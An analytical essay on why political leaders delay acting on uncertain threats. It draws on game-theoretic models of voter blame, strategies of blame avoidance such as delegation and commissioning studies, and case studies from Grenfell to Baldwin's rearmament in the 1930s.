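The formula treats the excuse as fixed, but people presumably accept it less readily as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose they excuse 95% of the blame if the flood was less than 50% likely, and none of it otherwise. If they recognise successful prevention, the minister's threshold is 67% with the excuse and 9% without it. She therefore starts building when the probability reaches 50%, because people then stop excusing her.

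The threshold is lower if the excuse weakens gradually as the threat becomes more likely. If people excuse 90% of the blame for missing a threat with a 10% chance, 50% at a 50% chance and 10% at a 90% chance, she builds once the probability reaches about 27%. That is still far above 1% but well below 67%. How quickly an excuse weakens may therefore matter as much as how strong it was at the start.

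People might also excuse a false alarm if the evidence had been unclear. If they blamed a leader half as much for an unnecessary barrier because the warning had seemed reasonable, the 67% threshold would fall to 50%. The French deputies who questioned Roselyne Bachelot about her unused vaccines were less forgiving, but other critics might not be. The formula also omits credit, which would lower the threshold if voters rewarded prevention as they tell survey researchers they would.

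### When nobody learns whether the threat was real

In Fishman and Klunover's model, hidden success can protect a leader. A competent incumbent knows *p*, the true probability of the disaster. After she acts, the truth about the threat stays hidden with probability *y*.

Fishman and Klunover first consider "backward-looking" voters, who judge her only on whether the decision seems right by election day. If she waits, she keeps office as long as there is no disaster, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. If she acts, she keeps office if the truth comes out and the threat was real, or if the truth stays hidden. Those chances add up to *p*(1 − *y*) + *y*. Acting gives her the better chance when

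*p*(1 − *y*) + *y* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > (1 − *y*)/(2 − *y*)

If the public learns the truth half the time, for example, her threshold is 1/3. The minister with the one-in-ten warning has a 90% chance of keeping office if she waits. Building gives her a better chance only if the truth would stay hidden more than 89% of the time.

Voters give her the benefit of the doubt because her decision to act is evidence about how probable the threat was. Suppose threats are spread evenly between impossible and certain, so that the average probability is one half. If a competent incumbent acts on those above one third, the threats she acts on have an average probability of two thirds. The possibility that she is incompetent and acts on every threat weakens the signal, but action still suggests that the threat was more probable than average. In the main version of the model, voters want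 action against any threat of above-average probability, so they approve.

Fishman and Klunover note that voters who dislike precautions may turn against an incumbent who acts whenever the truth stays hidden. Her threshold then becomes 1/(2 − *y*). The blame formula gives the same threshold if *F* equals *M*, people accept no excuses and *u* equals *y*.

| Chance that the truth stays hidden | Threshold if voters give her the benefit of the doubt | Threshold if they assume she was wrong |
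|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The thresholds move in opposite directions because voters draw different conclusions when nothing happens. If voters think the leader must have known something, secrecy about the threat hides her false alarms and makes acting safer for her. If they think there was never any danger, secrecy hides her successes and makes acting riskier for her.

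When voters are "forward-looking" and judge competence too, incumbents all make the same choice. Suppose, for example, that half of all politicians are competent, and that competent incumbents act on two thirds of threats while incompetent ones act on all of them. Only 40% of the incumbents who act are then competent, so voters would do better with a challenger, who has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent incumbent who wants to keep her job therefore has to ignore what she knows. Fishman and Klunover conclude that voters who look only at results get better policy.

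That conclusion depends on voters having no other way to judge competence, but a real minister can publish her evidence or let outside engineers check it. The model also treats every defeat as equally bad, so neither the price of the barrier nor the damage from the flood affects the backward-looking threshold. An incumbent whose threshold is 1/2 would ignore a 40% chance of losing a city or a car park.

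### Success that leaves the public unconvinced

Li and Zhou (2020), in *A Model of Crisis Management*, make a more pessimistic assumption about what people infer. In their main model, the government knows the danger is severe, but people don't believe the government knows more than they do, so they learn nothing from its decision to intervene. They judge the decision by what they believe afterwards, which Li and Zhou relate to hindsight bias.

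Suppose heavy intervention prevents a severe crisis 90% of the time and light intervention does so 30% of the time. The public doubts the danger and prefers light intervention. A crisis would convince everyone that the danger was severe, but without one people go on doubting. The public therefore approves of heavy intervention only if a crisis breaks out anyway, which happens 10% of the time. It approves of light intervention only if no crisis occurs, which happens 30% of the time, so a government that wants approval chooses light intervention.

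A second country that faces the same danger later can change this. Its public sees that the first country escaped and worries less, so its government chooses light intervention and will probably suffer the crisis. If it does, people in the first country learn that the danger was real. With the same numbers, heavy intervention by the first government now wins approval 73% of the time and light intervention 9%.

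Trust in the government would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and Zhou also consider a single country whose public knows that the government has better, though imperfect, information. The government then chooses the same policy regardless of its information, as Fishman and Klunover's incumbent does with forward-looking voters. It can choose heavy intervention only if the public was already worried enough.

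As anecdotal support, Li and Zhou mention that Americans did not fault Woodrow Wilson for his failures in the 1918 influenza pandemic or Dwight Eisenhower for his response to the one in 1957, but ridiculed Ford over swine flu in 1976. This fits their model, but the public may have expected much less of the federal government in 1918 than in 1976. They also suggest that the model helps explain why some countries hit early by Covid-19 took strict measures sooner than others, but they don't test this against data.

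People sometimes conclude nothing when a disaster doesn't happen. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, imagine a place where only a hurricane can show voters how well the incumbent has prepared. Voters initially think she is slightly better than any challenger, so without a hurricane they keep her. If a hurricane hits, they keep her only if it shows that the place was well prepared. If 70% of incumbents have prepared well, a hurricane cuts the share who keep office from 100% to 70%, even though voters don't blame them for the hurricane itself.

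This makes *M* hard to estimate from election results. A mayor may lose votes after a flood because people blame her for it, or because it showed them she was bad at her job. The example also suggests that popular incumbents have the most to lose from a disaster. An unpopular one might gain from a flood she handles well, since she would probably have lost the election without it.

Visible success seems to encourage people to pay for more prevention. In the laboratory experiment in *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction*, participants paid towards reducing a risk, and only some could see what had caused each outcome. People contributed less after a loss when they didn't know its cause, but more when they could see that their efforts had worked. They were paying for their own protection rather than judging a politician, so the experiment doesn't show whether voters would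 thank a minister for a barrier that visibly held back the river.

### Voters who suspect the money will be wasted

Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) shows that voters could fully understand the value of prevention and still punish a politician for spending more on it. In their model, voters can't observe politicians' motives and worry that some want the money for the wrong reasons. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them at very high rates.

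An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and propose an expensive barrier only when one is needed, which is 30% of the time. The other 20% always propose one, because they can divert some of the money to their friends. Of the politicians who propose barriers, only about 55% are honest. A voter who can't tell whether the barrier is needed should replace the proposer with a challenger, who has an 80% chance of being honest.

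An honest minister who wants to keep her job now has a reason not to propose the barrier, even if she knows it is needed. A dishonest one may also hold back to look honest. If everyone spends too little, voters can't infer anything bad about the incumbent from low spending, and they have no reason to think a challenger would spend more.

Voters object to the spending before anyone knows whether the flood will come, so the minister could have overwhelming evidence of danger and still hesitate if she couldn't share it convincingly. Neither blame for false alarms nor an excuse for inaction affects her decision in this case.

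Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion itself. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews and colleagues (2023) set up a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster. Leaders knew the true cost and could exaggerate it when they reported it. In some versions, leaders kept a benefit if citizens paid too much, and citizens in those versions trusted their leader less and contributed less. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes the participants as thirty students in groups of five, playing for real money.

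The game shows that people notice when a leader can profit from prevention, but not that they usually suspect real politicians of this or vote accordingly. Andrews told UConn Today about a small Oklahoma town where the mayor asked for disaster prevention money, gave few details about its use, and was able to embezzle $4 million. Residents would have good reason to be suspicious of the next proposal.

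In *The Unelected Hand?*, Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024) model a similar problem outside disaster policy. Voters associate some policies, such as lower corporate taxes, with politicians who serve special interests. An honest politician may avoid such a policy even when it is right, to look honest and win re-election. The model also includes a civil servant, whose proposal sometimes overrides the politician's. If this happens often enough, honest politicians stop avoiding the right policy. But giving the civil servant too much influence could be harmful, because the civil servant may serve special interests too.

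### Preparing for something that rarely happens

A leader may also neglect prevention because other work can win more votes. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden (2015) model a policymaker who wants to keep his job and must decide whether to prepare for a possible crisis. The public can't see his ability or his actions, and judges his ability by outcomes. If the crisis could be catastrophic, the public would want him to prepare. But if it is rare enough, he works instead on things that benefit people when there is no crisis.

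Suppose the minister has time either to improve hospitals or to prepare for a flood. Improving hospitals would raise her chance of re-election from 50% to 60% if no flood comes. Preparing would raise it from 10% to 90% if one does. With a 1% chance of a flood, improving hospitals adds 9.9 percentage points to her overall chance and preparing adds 0.8. On these invented numbers, she prepares only if the flood is more than 11% likely.

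Her threshold would be the same whether the flood killed ten people or ten thousand, as long as her chances in the election didn't change. This can happen even if voters don't resent false alarms and don't excuse her afterwards. In the example, they punish her severely for an unprepared city, but the punishment is so unlikely that it has little effect on her decision.

The model assumes that voters cannot see the preparation. If the minister could show them her flood plans before the election, she could get credit for the work in an ordinary year. The model therefore applies better to less visible work, such as training and maintenance, than to a billion-pound flood barrier.

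### Which evidence would tell them apart

These explanations all allow for too little prevention, but they differ on what would make a leader act sooner.

| Explanation | What it assumes about voters | What should make the leader act sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Blame formula with a strong excuse | They resent false alarms and forgive missed threats when the evidence was unclear | A warning on record |
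| Fishman and Klunover, with backward-looking voters | They judge results and trust her when the truth stays hidden | Less chance that the public learns a threat was not real |
| Gailmard and Patty | They can't tell public-spirited spending from self-serving spending | Proof that she can't profit from it |
| Fox and Van Weelden | They can't see preparation and infer ability from results | Preparation that voters can see, or more frequent disasters |

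Healy and Malhotra's study gives some support to Fox and Van Weelden, because the one prevention programme in it that seemed to win votes, Project Impact, was also unusually visible.

Gailmard and Patty's model implies that voters would punish a politician who spent more on prevention. Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign of this, but that is weak evidence against the model, because if politicians expected punishment, few would spend enough to provoke it. Respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues supported high-spending governors, which is more direct evidence against the model, but they knew what the money was for. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't be sure of this, so a better test would vary whether a hypothetical governor could profit from the contracts.

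A researcher could test Fishman and Klunover's model by describing the same precaution to three groups, then telling one that the threat was real, another that it wasn't, and the third that nobody would ever know. If people judged the precaution almost as favourably when the truth was unknown as when the threat was real, the fear of false alarms would be a poor explanation for delay in cases where the truth usually stays unknown. Few people in government seem to have suffered for the Year 2000 repairs, which is consistent with this, though it was also hard to blame any one person for them.

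Some delay may have nothing to do with how voters judge leaders. Galanis et al (2026) model a country that has just suffered a disaster. The disaster makes people think another is more likely, so they become more interested in prevention. But it also destroys output, and rebuilding uses up money, staff and political attention. If the second effect is larger, prevention falls even though people are more worried. To outsiders, such a government could look as if it were avoiding blame.

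Of these explanations, only the blame formula implies that a written warning should matter even if it tells the minister nothing new. A researcher could compare how much officials spent on precautions after receiving similar warnings in writing or in conversation. It would be hard to find written and spoken warnings that were equally well supported, because advisers probably put their most serious ones in writing.

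## What officeholders do instead of deciding

A written refusal to build a flood barrier can be used against a minister later, so she is safer if she never turns the proposal down. She can keep it from reaching the cabinet, ask someone else to decide, or order a study, and in each case nobody builds the barrier.

Weaver's 1986 paper lists eight ways in which politicians avoid blame. For the minister, they would mean roughly this:

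| Weaver's strategy | What the minister does |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps the choice from coming up for decision |
| Redefine the issue | Finds an option that hides or spreads the cost, such as a small charge on every water bill |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends to put off a loss, such as by patching an old flood wall every year |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the unpopular decision |
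| Find a scapegoat | Blames someone else, such as the predecessor who cut the flood budget |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Joins the popular side once she can tell which it is |
| Circle the wagons | Shares the decision with as many other politicians as possible |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Supports rules that stop her offering voters popular things she thinks are bad policy |

Delay is not listed separately, although it is a common way of limiting the agenda. It fits more clearly into Hood's later grouping of strategies into three types, which *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* describes as the most widely used. Presentational strategies change what people think of an event, for example by justifying it. Agency strategies change who is responsible, and policy strategies change what the government does so that there is less to blame anyone for. Hinterleitner and Sager count postponement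 as an agency strategy, along with delegating a decision and spreading responsibility among many people.

### Before and after the blame arrives

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. Before anyone is angry, an officeholder tries to stop a problem from becoming a public controversy and prepares her defence in case it does. Once people are angry, she tries to keep her job and reputation.

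Agency and policy strategies work mainly when officeholders adopt them in advance, because hurried ones aren't credible. If the minister set up an independent flood agency the week after a flood, hardly anyone would accept that the agency had been responsible. By then she would have to rely on presentation, or on gestures such as launching an inquiry.

Delaying action on a warning is therefore anticipatory blame avoidance. When the minister orders a three-year study of the river, nobody has lost a house or accused her of anything. If the flood comes in the second year, she can say that she took the warning seriously and was waiting for the results. A study ordered after the flood would be reactive, and she couldn't use it to explain why there was no barrier.

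An officeholder who hides or delegates a decision in anticipation of blame can't easily claim credit if it turns out well. She also can't delegate everything, so Hinterleitner and Sager expect her to save anticipatory methods for the subjects most likely to cause trouble. Once she is under attack, she has no reason to limit her efforts to avoid blame.

Researchers find anticipatory blame avoidance hard to observe because a minister who succeeds at it prevents the controversy they would study. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy areas, since they would expect officeholders to delegate more where the risk of blame is greater. Such a comparison would be suggestive at best, because risky subjects like nuclear safety also tend to need specialists, and officeholders may delegate for that reason instead.

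### Keeping the question off the agenda

Keeping a proposal off the agenda weakens both parts of blame, the belief that the harm was avoidable and the belief that an officeholder is responsible for it. If nobody has ever proposed a flood barrier, a flood seems less avoidable, and no minister has refused to build one.

In 2010 scientists advising North Carolina's coastal commission recommended planning for a sea-level rise of 39 inches by 2100. Developers and some local officials objected that the figure was speculative and would hurt property values. In 2012 the legislature passed a law that stopped state agencies from adopting official rates of sea-level rise for regulation until July 2016 and ordered another study. The commission later told the scientists to look only thirty years ahead, a period over which they expected a much smaller rise.

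The law's supporters may have sincerely doubted the forecast, and they were also protecting constituents who stood to lose money. The law spared state officials, for several years, from deciding whether to restrict building on land that the sea might reach. But the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked it on national television, and many people who had never heard of the coastal commission learned what its scientists had predicted.

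Agenda limitation can also fail because the subject is too prominent to hide, or because someone leaks the warning. A minister who suppressed a report is then worse off than one who never received it. Even if the warning stays secret, her officials can't price a barrier or look for a site while pretending that nobody has suggested building one. If she changes her mind, she has to start from nothing.

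Politicians sometimes keep quiet about a subject so that they can act on it. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of Switzerland, where economic integration with the European Union is a sensitive topic. Scholars there have noticed that officials increasingly reach international agreements behind closed doors and adapt national laws indirectly. A government could presumably prepare for an uncertain threat in the same way, if the preparations were cheap enough to go unnoticed.

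### Letting someone else decide

A minister can pass a decision to an independent regulator, a commission of experts, local councils or private firms. This changes who seems responsible for any loss, but not the loss itself.

The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it in a 2012 laboratory experiment. One player could split some money fairly or unfairly, or let a second player choose. If the second player chose the unfair split, the people who lost out mostly punished the second player, even though the first could have prevented it. In politics, how much blame shifts depends on whether people accept that the decision really belonged to someone else.

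In 2020, British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science" on Covid-19. Their advisers could estimate how quickly the virus would spread, but no scientist could tell them how many deaths would justify closing schools and businesses. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, later told the public inquiry that the phrase had become a "millstone" for him and the chief scientific adviser. In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that governments had done "too little, too late", and it criticised both ministers and parts of the scientific advice.

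The ministers may have used the phrase mainly to persuade people to follow the rules. It was a weak way to shift responsibility, because everyone knew they had kept the legal power to impose a lockdown. An officeholder who wants to give up responsibility usually has to give up the power as well. If the minister let an independent agency decide on flood barriers, she could no longer stop it from building an ugly one in her own constituency.

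She also needs the formal authority to hand the decision over, and the people who receive it may object. Councils would certainly object if she gave them responsibility for a £1 billion barrier without the money for it. They might then pass the decision back to her, and the town would have no barrier and could blame both her and the councils.

Passing the buck can also get a decision made. In his 2013 paper, Weaver recommends temporary commissions as a way out of deadlock, because their members can bargain in private without defending a party position. For years, members of the US Congress had protected military bases in their own districts. But from 1988 Congress let independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close, and many of those bases closed.

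### Waiting for another study

Delay lets a minister keep the excuse that the evidence was unclear, because she can say the experts have not finished their study. It may also mean that somebody else is in office when the disaster comes. Suppose the one-in-ten chance of a flood is spread evenly over five years, and she expects to change jobs after two. A two-year study would last until she leaves, and the chance of a flood before then is only 4%.

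In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. In March 2013 the coroner recommended that the British government review its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The responsible minister, Eric Pickles, replied that a new edition would appear in 2016 or 2017. A group of MPs pressed for faster action, but in 2014 a junior minister told them he had seen nothing to suggest that the changes they wanted were urgent. The new edition had not appeared by June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower, another London block, killed 72 people.

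A public inquiry reported in 2024 that the department had been so committed to deregulation that it neglected or delayed matters affecting people's safety. Dislike of new rules may therefore explain the delay better than fear of blame. But the delay did spread responsibility among the several ministers who had been in charge of building regulations since the coroner's letter, none of whom had refused to carry out the review.

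The promised review also proved that the government had known of the concern, which is one risk of this strategy. Another is that the study may produce a clear answer. If the minister's experts return after two years and put the chance of a flood at one in five, her own study has removed her excuse for waiting. And if the river floods before they report, voters may not care how thorough the study was.

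### What an inquiry does for the government that appoints it

Governments also order public inquiries after disasters. British critics often accuse them of kicking the problem "into the long grass", meaning that an inquiry makes people lose interest. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested this by counting newspaper articles about 40 British disasters, scandals and policy failures between 1984 and 2003. The government appointed an independent public inquiry into 18 of them. Newspapers reported calls for an inquiry into each of the other 22, but none followed.

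In the first two weeks, the average newspaper ran about 56 articles a week on each event that led to an inquiry and 36 on each event that did not. Coverage then fell sharply in both groups, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found no statistically significant difference in how fast it fell over eight weeks.

In an earlier version of the analysis, coverage had seemed to fall faster after an inquiry, but that version compared inquiries with much less prominent events. The biggest stories lose the most coverage in the first few weeks whatever the government does, and the correlation between initial coverage and the early drop was 0.92. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose events with more similar initial coverage, the apparent effect of inquiries disappeared. He suspects commentators make the same mistake when a huge scandal fades after a minister announces an inquiry.

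With 40 events, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also stopped after eight weeks, although inquiries can last for years, and the number of articles doesn't show whether their tone became less hostile. Sulitzeanu-Kenan acknowledges both of these limits.

Two online experiments with 474 British citizens did not support the idea that appointing an inquiry helps a minister by making her look concerned rather than guilty. The experiments, reported in *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006), tested whether appointing an inquiry changes how much responsibility people assign to the politician who appoints it.

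Even so, politicians seem to appoint inquiries to avoid blame. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) finds that short-term blame avoidance strongly influences the decision, along with media attention and the government's popularity. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, a review of the research, reports that patterns of blame help predict whether a government will appoint one. *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment* (Thomas and Cooper, 2020) argues that an event gets more attention if the public can relate to the victims, see what went wrong and find someone to blame.

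These findings are compatible if ministers overestimate how much an inquiry will help them, or if they appoint one because refusing would be worse. The second explanation fits the recent rise in the number of inquiries. According to Solicitors Journal, which cites the Institute for Government, the UK launched 63 inquiries between 2005 and 2025, up from 41 in the previous twenty years. In January 2026, a record 26 were under way or announced.

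A minister who has to accept an inquiry may still be able to shape it. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (2024) describes how ministers have traditionally been able to set an inquiry's terms, choose its chair, control its resources and ignore its recommendations. To investigate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's government proposed a new ad hoc body instead of a state commission of inquiry, whose members the president of the Supreme Court would have chosen. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, objected that the new body seemed designed to serve particular political interests. The government's supporters replied that they did not trust the court to be impartial.

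Much less research covers commissions that study a problem before a government decides what to do, although these are closer to the minister's study of the river. Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021) note in *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* that earlier work mostly treated such bodies as sources of expertise or as places where organised interests negotiate. They examined commissions in Denmark and Norway from 1971 to 2017 to see whether political conditions also affect the decision to appoint one.

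### Accepting the blame

The research on inquiries suggests that this popular way of escaping blame may not work very well. Miller and Reeves go further and argue that elected executives often do better by accepting blame. In their experiments, some Americans read about an executive who took responsibility for a crisis, others read about one who blamed somebody else, and a control group read neither response. Some crises were invented and others were real. Participants came from a nationally representative survey panel and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

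Miller and Reeves found that executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting either made no difference to people's opinions or made them worse. These results held after they allowed for the severity of the crisis and which party people supported. They attribute most of the benefit of accepting blame to people seeing the executive as a stronger leader. This explanation is less certain, because they randomly varied what the executive said but not how strong a leader people thought the executive was.

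President John F. Kennedy publicly took responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and soon afterwards his Gallup approval rating reached 83%. Americans often rally behind a president in a foreign crisis, so he might have gained support even if he had blamed the CIA.

Politicians still have good reasons to deflect blame. The participants in the experiments had just read about a crisis, whereas a real politician may hope most voters will never connect a crisis with her. Opponents can replay a confession at the next election, and lawyers can quote it in court. Denying responsibility also leaves a politician free to admit it later, but she can't take back an admission.

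The prime minister may also sacrifice a minister to make the government more popular, and admitting fault makes this easier. Hinterleitner and Sager add that voters are more forgiving when the person admitting fault is popular and trusted. Leaders in the most trouble may therefore gain the least from admitting fault.

If accepting blame does work, it doesn't necessarily make leaders act sooner on a warning. In the blame formula, a minister's threshold for acting depends on how blame for a missed threat compares with blame for a false alarm. If accepting blame halves both, her threshold stays the same. If it reduces her blame more after a flood than after building a needless barrier, she can wait longer.

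### Telling study from stalling

Some studies are worth waiting for, but a minister may also order one as an excuse to delay. She is more likely to want an answer if the study has a stated question, a deadline, a budget and a decision that depends on the result. Her press release would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which she wants.

She should choose a question whose answer could change what she does. A £1 billion barrier that prevents £20 billion of damage is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 5%, so she needs to know whether it is above or below that figure. A study meant to "improve understanding of the river" could go on forever. The Institute for Government (2025) says that British public inquiries similarly lack a clear and shared purpose. It finds that countries with better practice pay more attention to purpose when they set up an inquiry.

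The deadline matters because the flood may come during the study. Suppose the study will show that the true chance is either 18% or 2%, with equal probability. If the minister builds now, the country gains £1 billion on average, which is the £2 billion of expected damage avoided minus the cost of the barrier. If she knew the result immediately, she would build only if the chance were 18%, and the average gain would rise to £1.3 billion.

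Now suppose the risk is spread evenly over five years and the barrier works as soon as she orders it. Before paying for the study, waiting six months for its results would give an average gain of £1.12 billion, which is more than building now would give. A one-year study would give only £0.94 billion. The study is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about ten months, even though a longer one would be just as accurate.

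A study's budget shows whether anyone expects it to succeed. If the experts need new river gauges and the minister hasn't paid for any, she probably isn't in a hurry to get the results.

A decision tied to the answer is the hardest of the four signs to fake. Weaver describes laws under which a trigger, such as the deficit reaching a certain level, automatically changes a programme unless Congress votes to stop it. The minister could announce that construction of the barrier will begin if the study puts the chance of a flood above 5%. If it did, she would have to cancel the barrier publicly to avoid building it. But politicians can cancel triggers too. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress voted seventeen times to put off automatic cuts in what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors, and in 2015 it abolished the formula that set the cuts.

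None of these signs is conclusive. North Carolina's second sea-level study had a question and a deadline, but the commission's thirty-year limit meant it did not cover the forecast that had caused the argument. The British government set a date for its new fire guidance and missed it. A minister who really wants to know the answer may also fail to get funding from the treasury.

London's flood barrier shows how hard it can be to judge a delay, even afterwards. A North Sea storm killed about 300 people in eastern England in 1953, and the following year a government committee recommended looking into a barrier across the Thames. Officials and shipping interests then argued for years about designs with gaps wide enough for large ships. In 1966 the government asked the mathematician Hermann Bondi to review the question, and he recommended a barrier in 1967. Parliament authorised it in 1972, and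 it came into use in 1982. By then most large ships had stopped using the docks upstream, so the engineers could build narrower gates. Nobody had delayed the barrier to gain that advantage. London had gone almost thirty years without a barrier, but no storm flooded the centre of the city in that time.

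## British rearmament in the 1930s

Stanley Baldwin, who led Britain's Conservative Party from 1923 to 1937, is the leader most famously accused of delaying his country's defence for fear of losing votes. Critics later said that he knew Nazi Germany was rearming, hid it from voters to win the 1935 election, and admitted this to the House of Commons a year later. Williamson (2004), in *Baldwin's Reputation*, shows that most of this is untrue. But Baldwin did think, in 1933 and 1934, that his party would lose an election fought on rearmament.

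### From the first warnings to the 1937 programme

In the 1920s British governments planned their forces on the Ten Year Rule, the assumption that no major war would come for ten years. The National Government dropped the rule in 1932, but the World Disarmament Conference had just opened in Geneva, and ministers hoped an agreement would spare them the cost of new weapons. The government was a mostly Conservative coalition that held more than 550 of the 615 seats in the Commons. Ramsay MacDonald, a former Labour leader, was prime minister, and Baldwin was in effect his deputy.

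Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933, and warnings reached the cabinet within months. *Britain and the Coming of War, 1932–39* (Lewis, 1986), an essay hostile to Baldwin, describes a despatch of 26 April from Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin. Rumbold quoted *Mein Kampf* and wrote that "Germany's neighbours have reason to be vigilant". By May the Foreign Office knew that Germany was secretly rearming. Its most senior official, Sir Robert Vansittart, sent the cabinet recommendations that changed nothing, and in August he wrote that he had no doubt about the Nazis' ultimate intentions.

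These warnings were right about Germany's intentions, but nobody could say how many aircraft it would have in three years. In March 1934 Baldwin promised the Commons that Britain would not be weaker in the air than any country within striking distance. That July the government announced 41 new squadrons for the Royal Air Force over five years, and in March 1935 it published a white paper, or policy statement, arguing for general rearmament. Later that month Hitler brought back conscription and told British ministers that his air force already matched theirs. In May Baldwin admitted that he had been wrong about future German aircraft production, and the government enlarged its plans again. Winston Churchill, a Conservative outside the government and its best-known critic on defence, called the new measures "a most formidable and tremendous advance in British defence".

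Baldwin became prime minister in June 1935 and won a general election on 14 November. White papers in 1936 and 1937 then set out much larger programmes, the second of which put the cost at £1,500 million over five years. The rounded totals for defence spending show how late most of the increase came:

| Financial year | Defence spending |
|---|---|
| 1933–34 | £108 million |
| 1934–35 | £114 million |
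| 1935–36 | £137 million |
| 1936–37 | £186 million |
| 1937–38 | about £260 million |

Spending rose by only £6 million in the year after Rumbold and Vansittart gave their warnings. The government paid for orders some time after placing them, so the figures somewhat understate how quickly it acted. Even allowing for this delay, it did little before 1935.

### What East Fulham showed

On 25 October 1933, eleven days after Germany walked out of the disarmament conference, the Conservatives lost a by-election in East Fulham, in west London. Labour's John Wilmot beat the Conservative by 17,790 votes to 12,950, according to *British Election*, a cable report in the New Zealand press. Two years earlier, the Conservatives had won the seat by 23,438 to 8,917, with 1,788 votes for a Liberal, according to the Southland Times' *Labour Gain* (1933). Labour's share of the vote rose from 26% to 58%. Wilmot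 said the result meant that the British people wanted their government to begin general disarmament at once.

Baldwin later described East Fulham as a seat lost by "about 7,000 votes on no issue but the pacifist". The real margin was 4,840, and peace was not the only issue. The News Chronicle, a Liberal newspaper, called peace the main issue but also said East Fulham had voted for "better houses, not bigger battleships".

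The government was also losing votes where hardly anyone was talking about Germany. The Spectator (1933) reported that the Conservative majority fell from 13,144 to 2,786 at a Liverpool by-election in January, before Hitler took office. It attributed the rise in Labour's vote to unemployment and the means test, under which officials checked a household's income before paying relief. Labour was also bound to recover somewhat in both seats, because they had last voted in 1931, when the party collapsed after a financial crisis and was left with only 52 seats nationally.

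Historians took up the argument in the 1970s. In their biography of Baldwin, Keith Middlemas and John Barnes had used the by-elections of 1933 to 1935 to support his account of public feeling. C. T. Stannage replied with a study of East Fulham that gave more weight to domestic grievances. Martin Ceadel then pointed out that people in the 1930s used the word "pacifist" loosely, both for those who rejected all war and for those who wanted the League of Nations to keep the peace, by force if necessary. Voters of the second kind might have accepted rearmament if a politician had explained it in the right way.

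The next result in East Fulham fits the view that the 1933 by-election was an ordinary mid-term protest fairly well. UK Parliament records show that the Conservatives won the seat back in 1935 by 18,743 votes to 17,689. Labour had lost only 101 votes since the by-election, while the Conservatives had gained nearly 5,800. These totals are consistent with many Conservatives staying at home in 1933 and voting in 1935, but they can't show how individual voters behaved.

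East Fulham could have influenced Baldwin even if he misread it, but Williamson notes that nothing Baldwin said about the by-election at the time has survived. The evidence that it frightened him is his own account from three years later, when he was under attack for starting rearmament late and needed to explain the delay. Nine months after East Fulham, the government announced the 41 squadrons anyway and easily defeated Labour's censure motion over them.

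### The speech of 12 November 1936

Churchill opened the attack that day. According to Hansard's *Seventh Day*, the official record of the debate, he described a government "decided only to be undecided, resolved to be irresolute". He complained more specifically that ministers could have ordered machine tools before the 1935 election. Spending a couple of million pounds on that preliminary work, he said, would have saved many months without causing serious trouble with voters or foreign governments. He completely rejected the claim that the government had no mandate to rearm until the election. He said that ministers' responsibility for public safety "is absolute and requires no mandate", and that this government had enormous majorities ready to vote for whatever it asked.

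Baldwin replied that he would speak "with an appalling frankness". He recalled the disarmament conference, the strength of pacifist feeling and the loss of East Fulham, and asked what chance there had been of the country giving a mandate for rearmament within a year or two. He asked whether "this pacific democracy" would have rallied to that call at that moment if he had told voters that Germany was rearming and Britain must too, and said he could think of no surer way to lose the election.

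The next day Churchill told a friend he had never heard "such a squalid confession from a public man" (Langworth, 2011, *Churchill's Consistency*). In his 1948 war memoirs he wrote that a prime minister had admitted neglecting national safety "because he was afraid of losing the election". Readers naturally took this to mean the 1935 election.

Reginald Bassett, a lecturer at the London School of Economics, went back to the full text of Baldwin's speech that year. The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1948) summarises his case. Shortly before the famous sentences, Baldwin had said "I am speaking of 1933 and 1934", so the election he described losing was a hypothetical one in those years. He went on to say that he had waited for a better moment and then won a mandate, "with a large majority", for something nobody would have thought possible twelve months earlier. Churchill had made much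 the same point that afternoon, before Baldwin spoke, when he told the Commons that Baldwin had laid out the case for rearmament in 1935 and "fought, and largely won, the General Election upon that issue".

Neither statement appeared in *Arms and the Covenant*, the 1938 collection of Churchill's speeches that his son Randolph edited. Williamson found that the book cut off Baldwin's passage before his remark about the mandate, and removed Churchill's remark about the election from his own speech without marking the omission. Later writers copied the short version. Langworth, who generally takes Churchill's side, concedes that the quotation was selective and unfairly implied that Baldwin meant the actual election of 1935. In 1986 Lewis still left out the sentence about 1933 and 1934, and offered the size of the 1935 victory as proof that Baldwin had been wrong, although that result can't show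 what would have happened in an election two years earlier.

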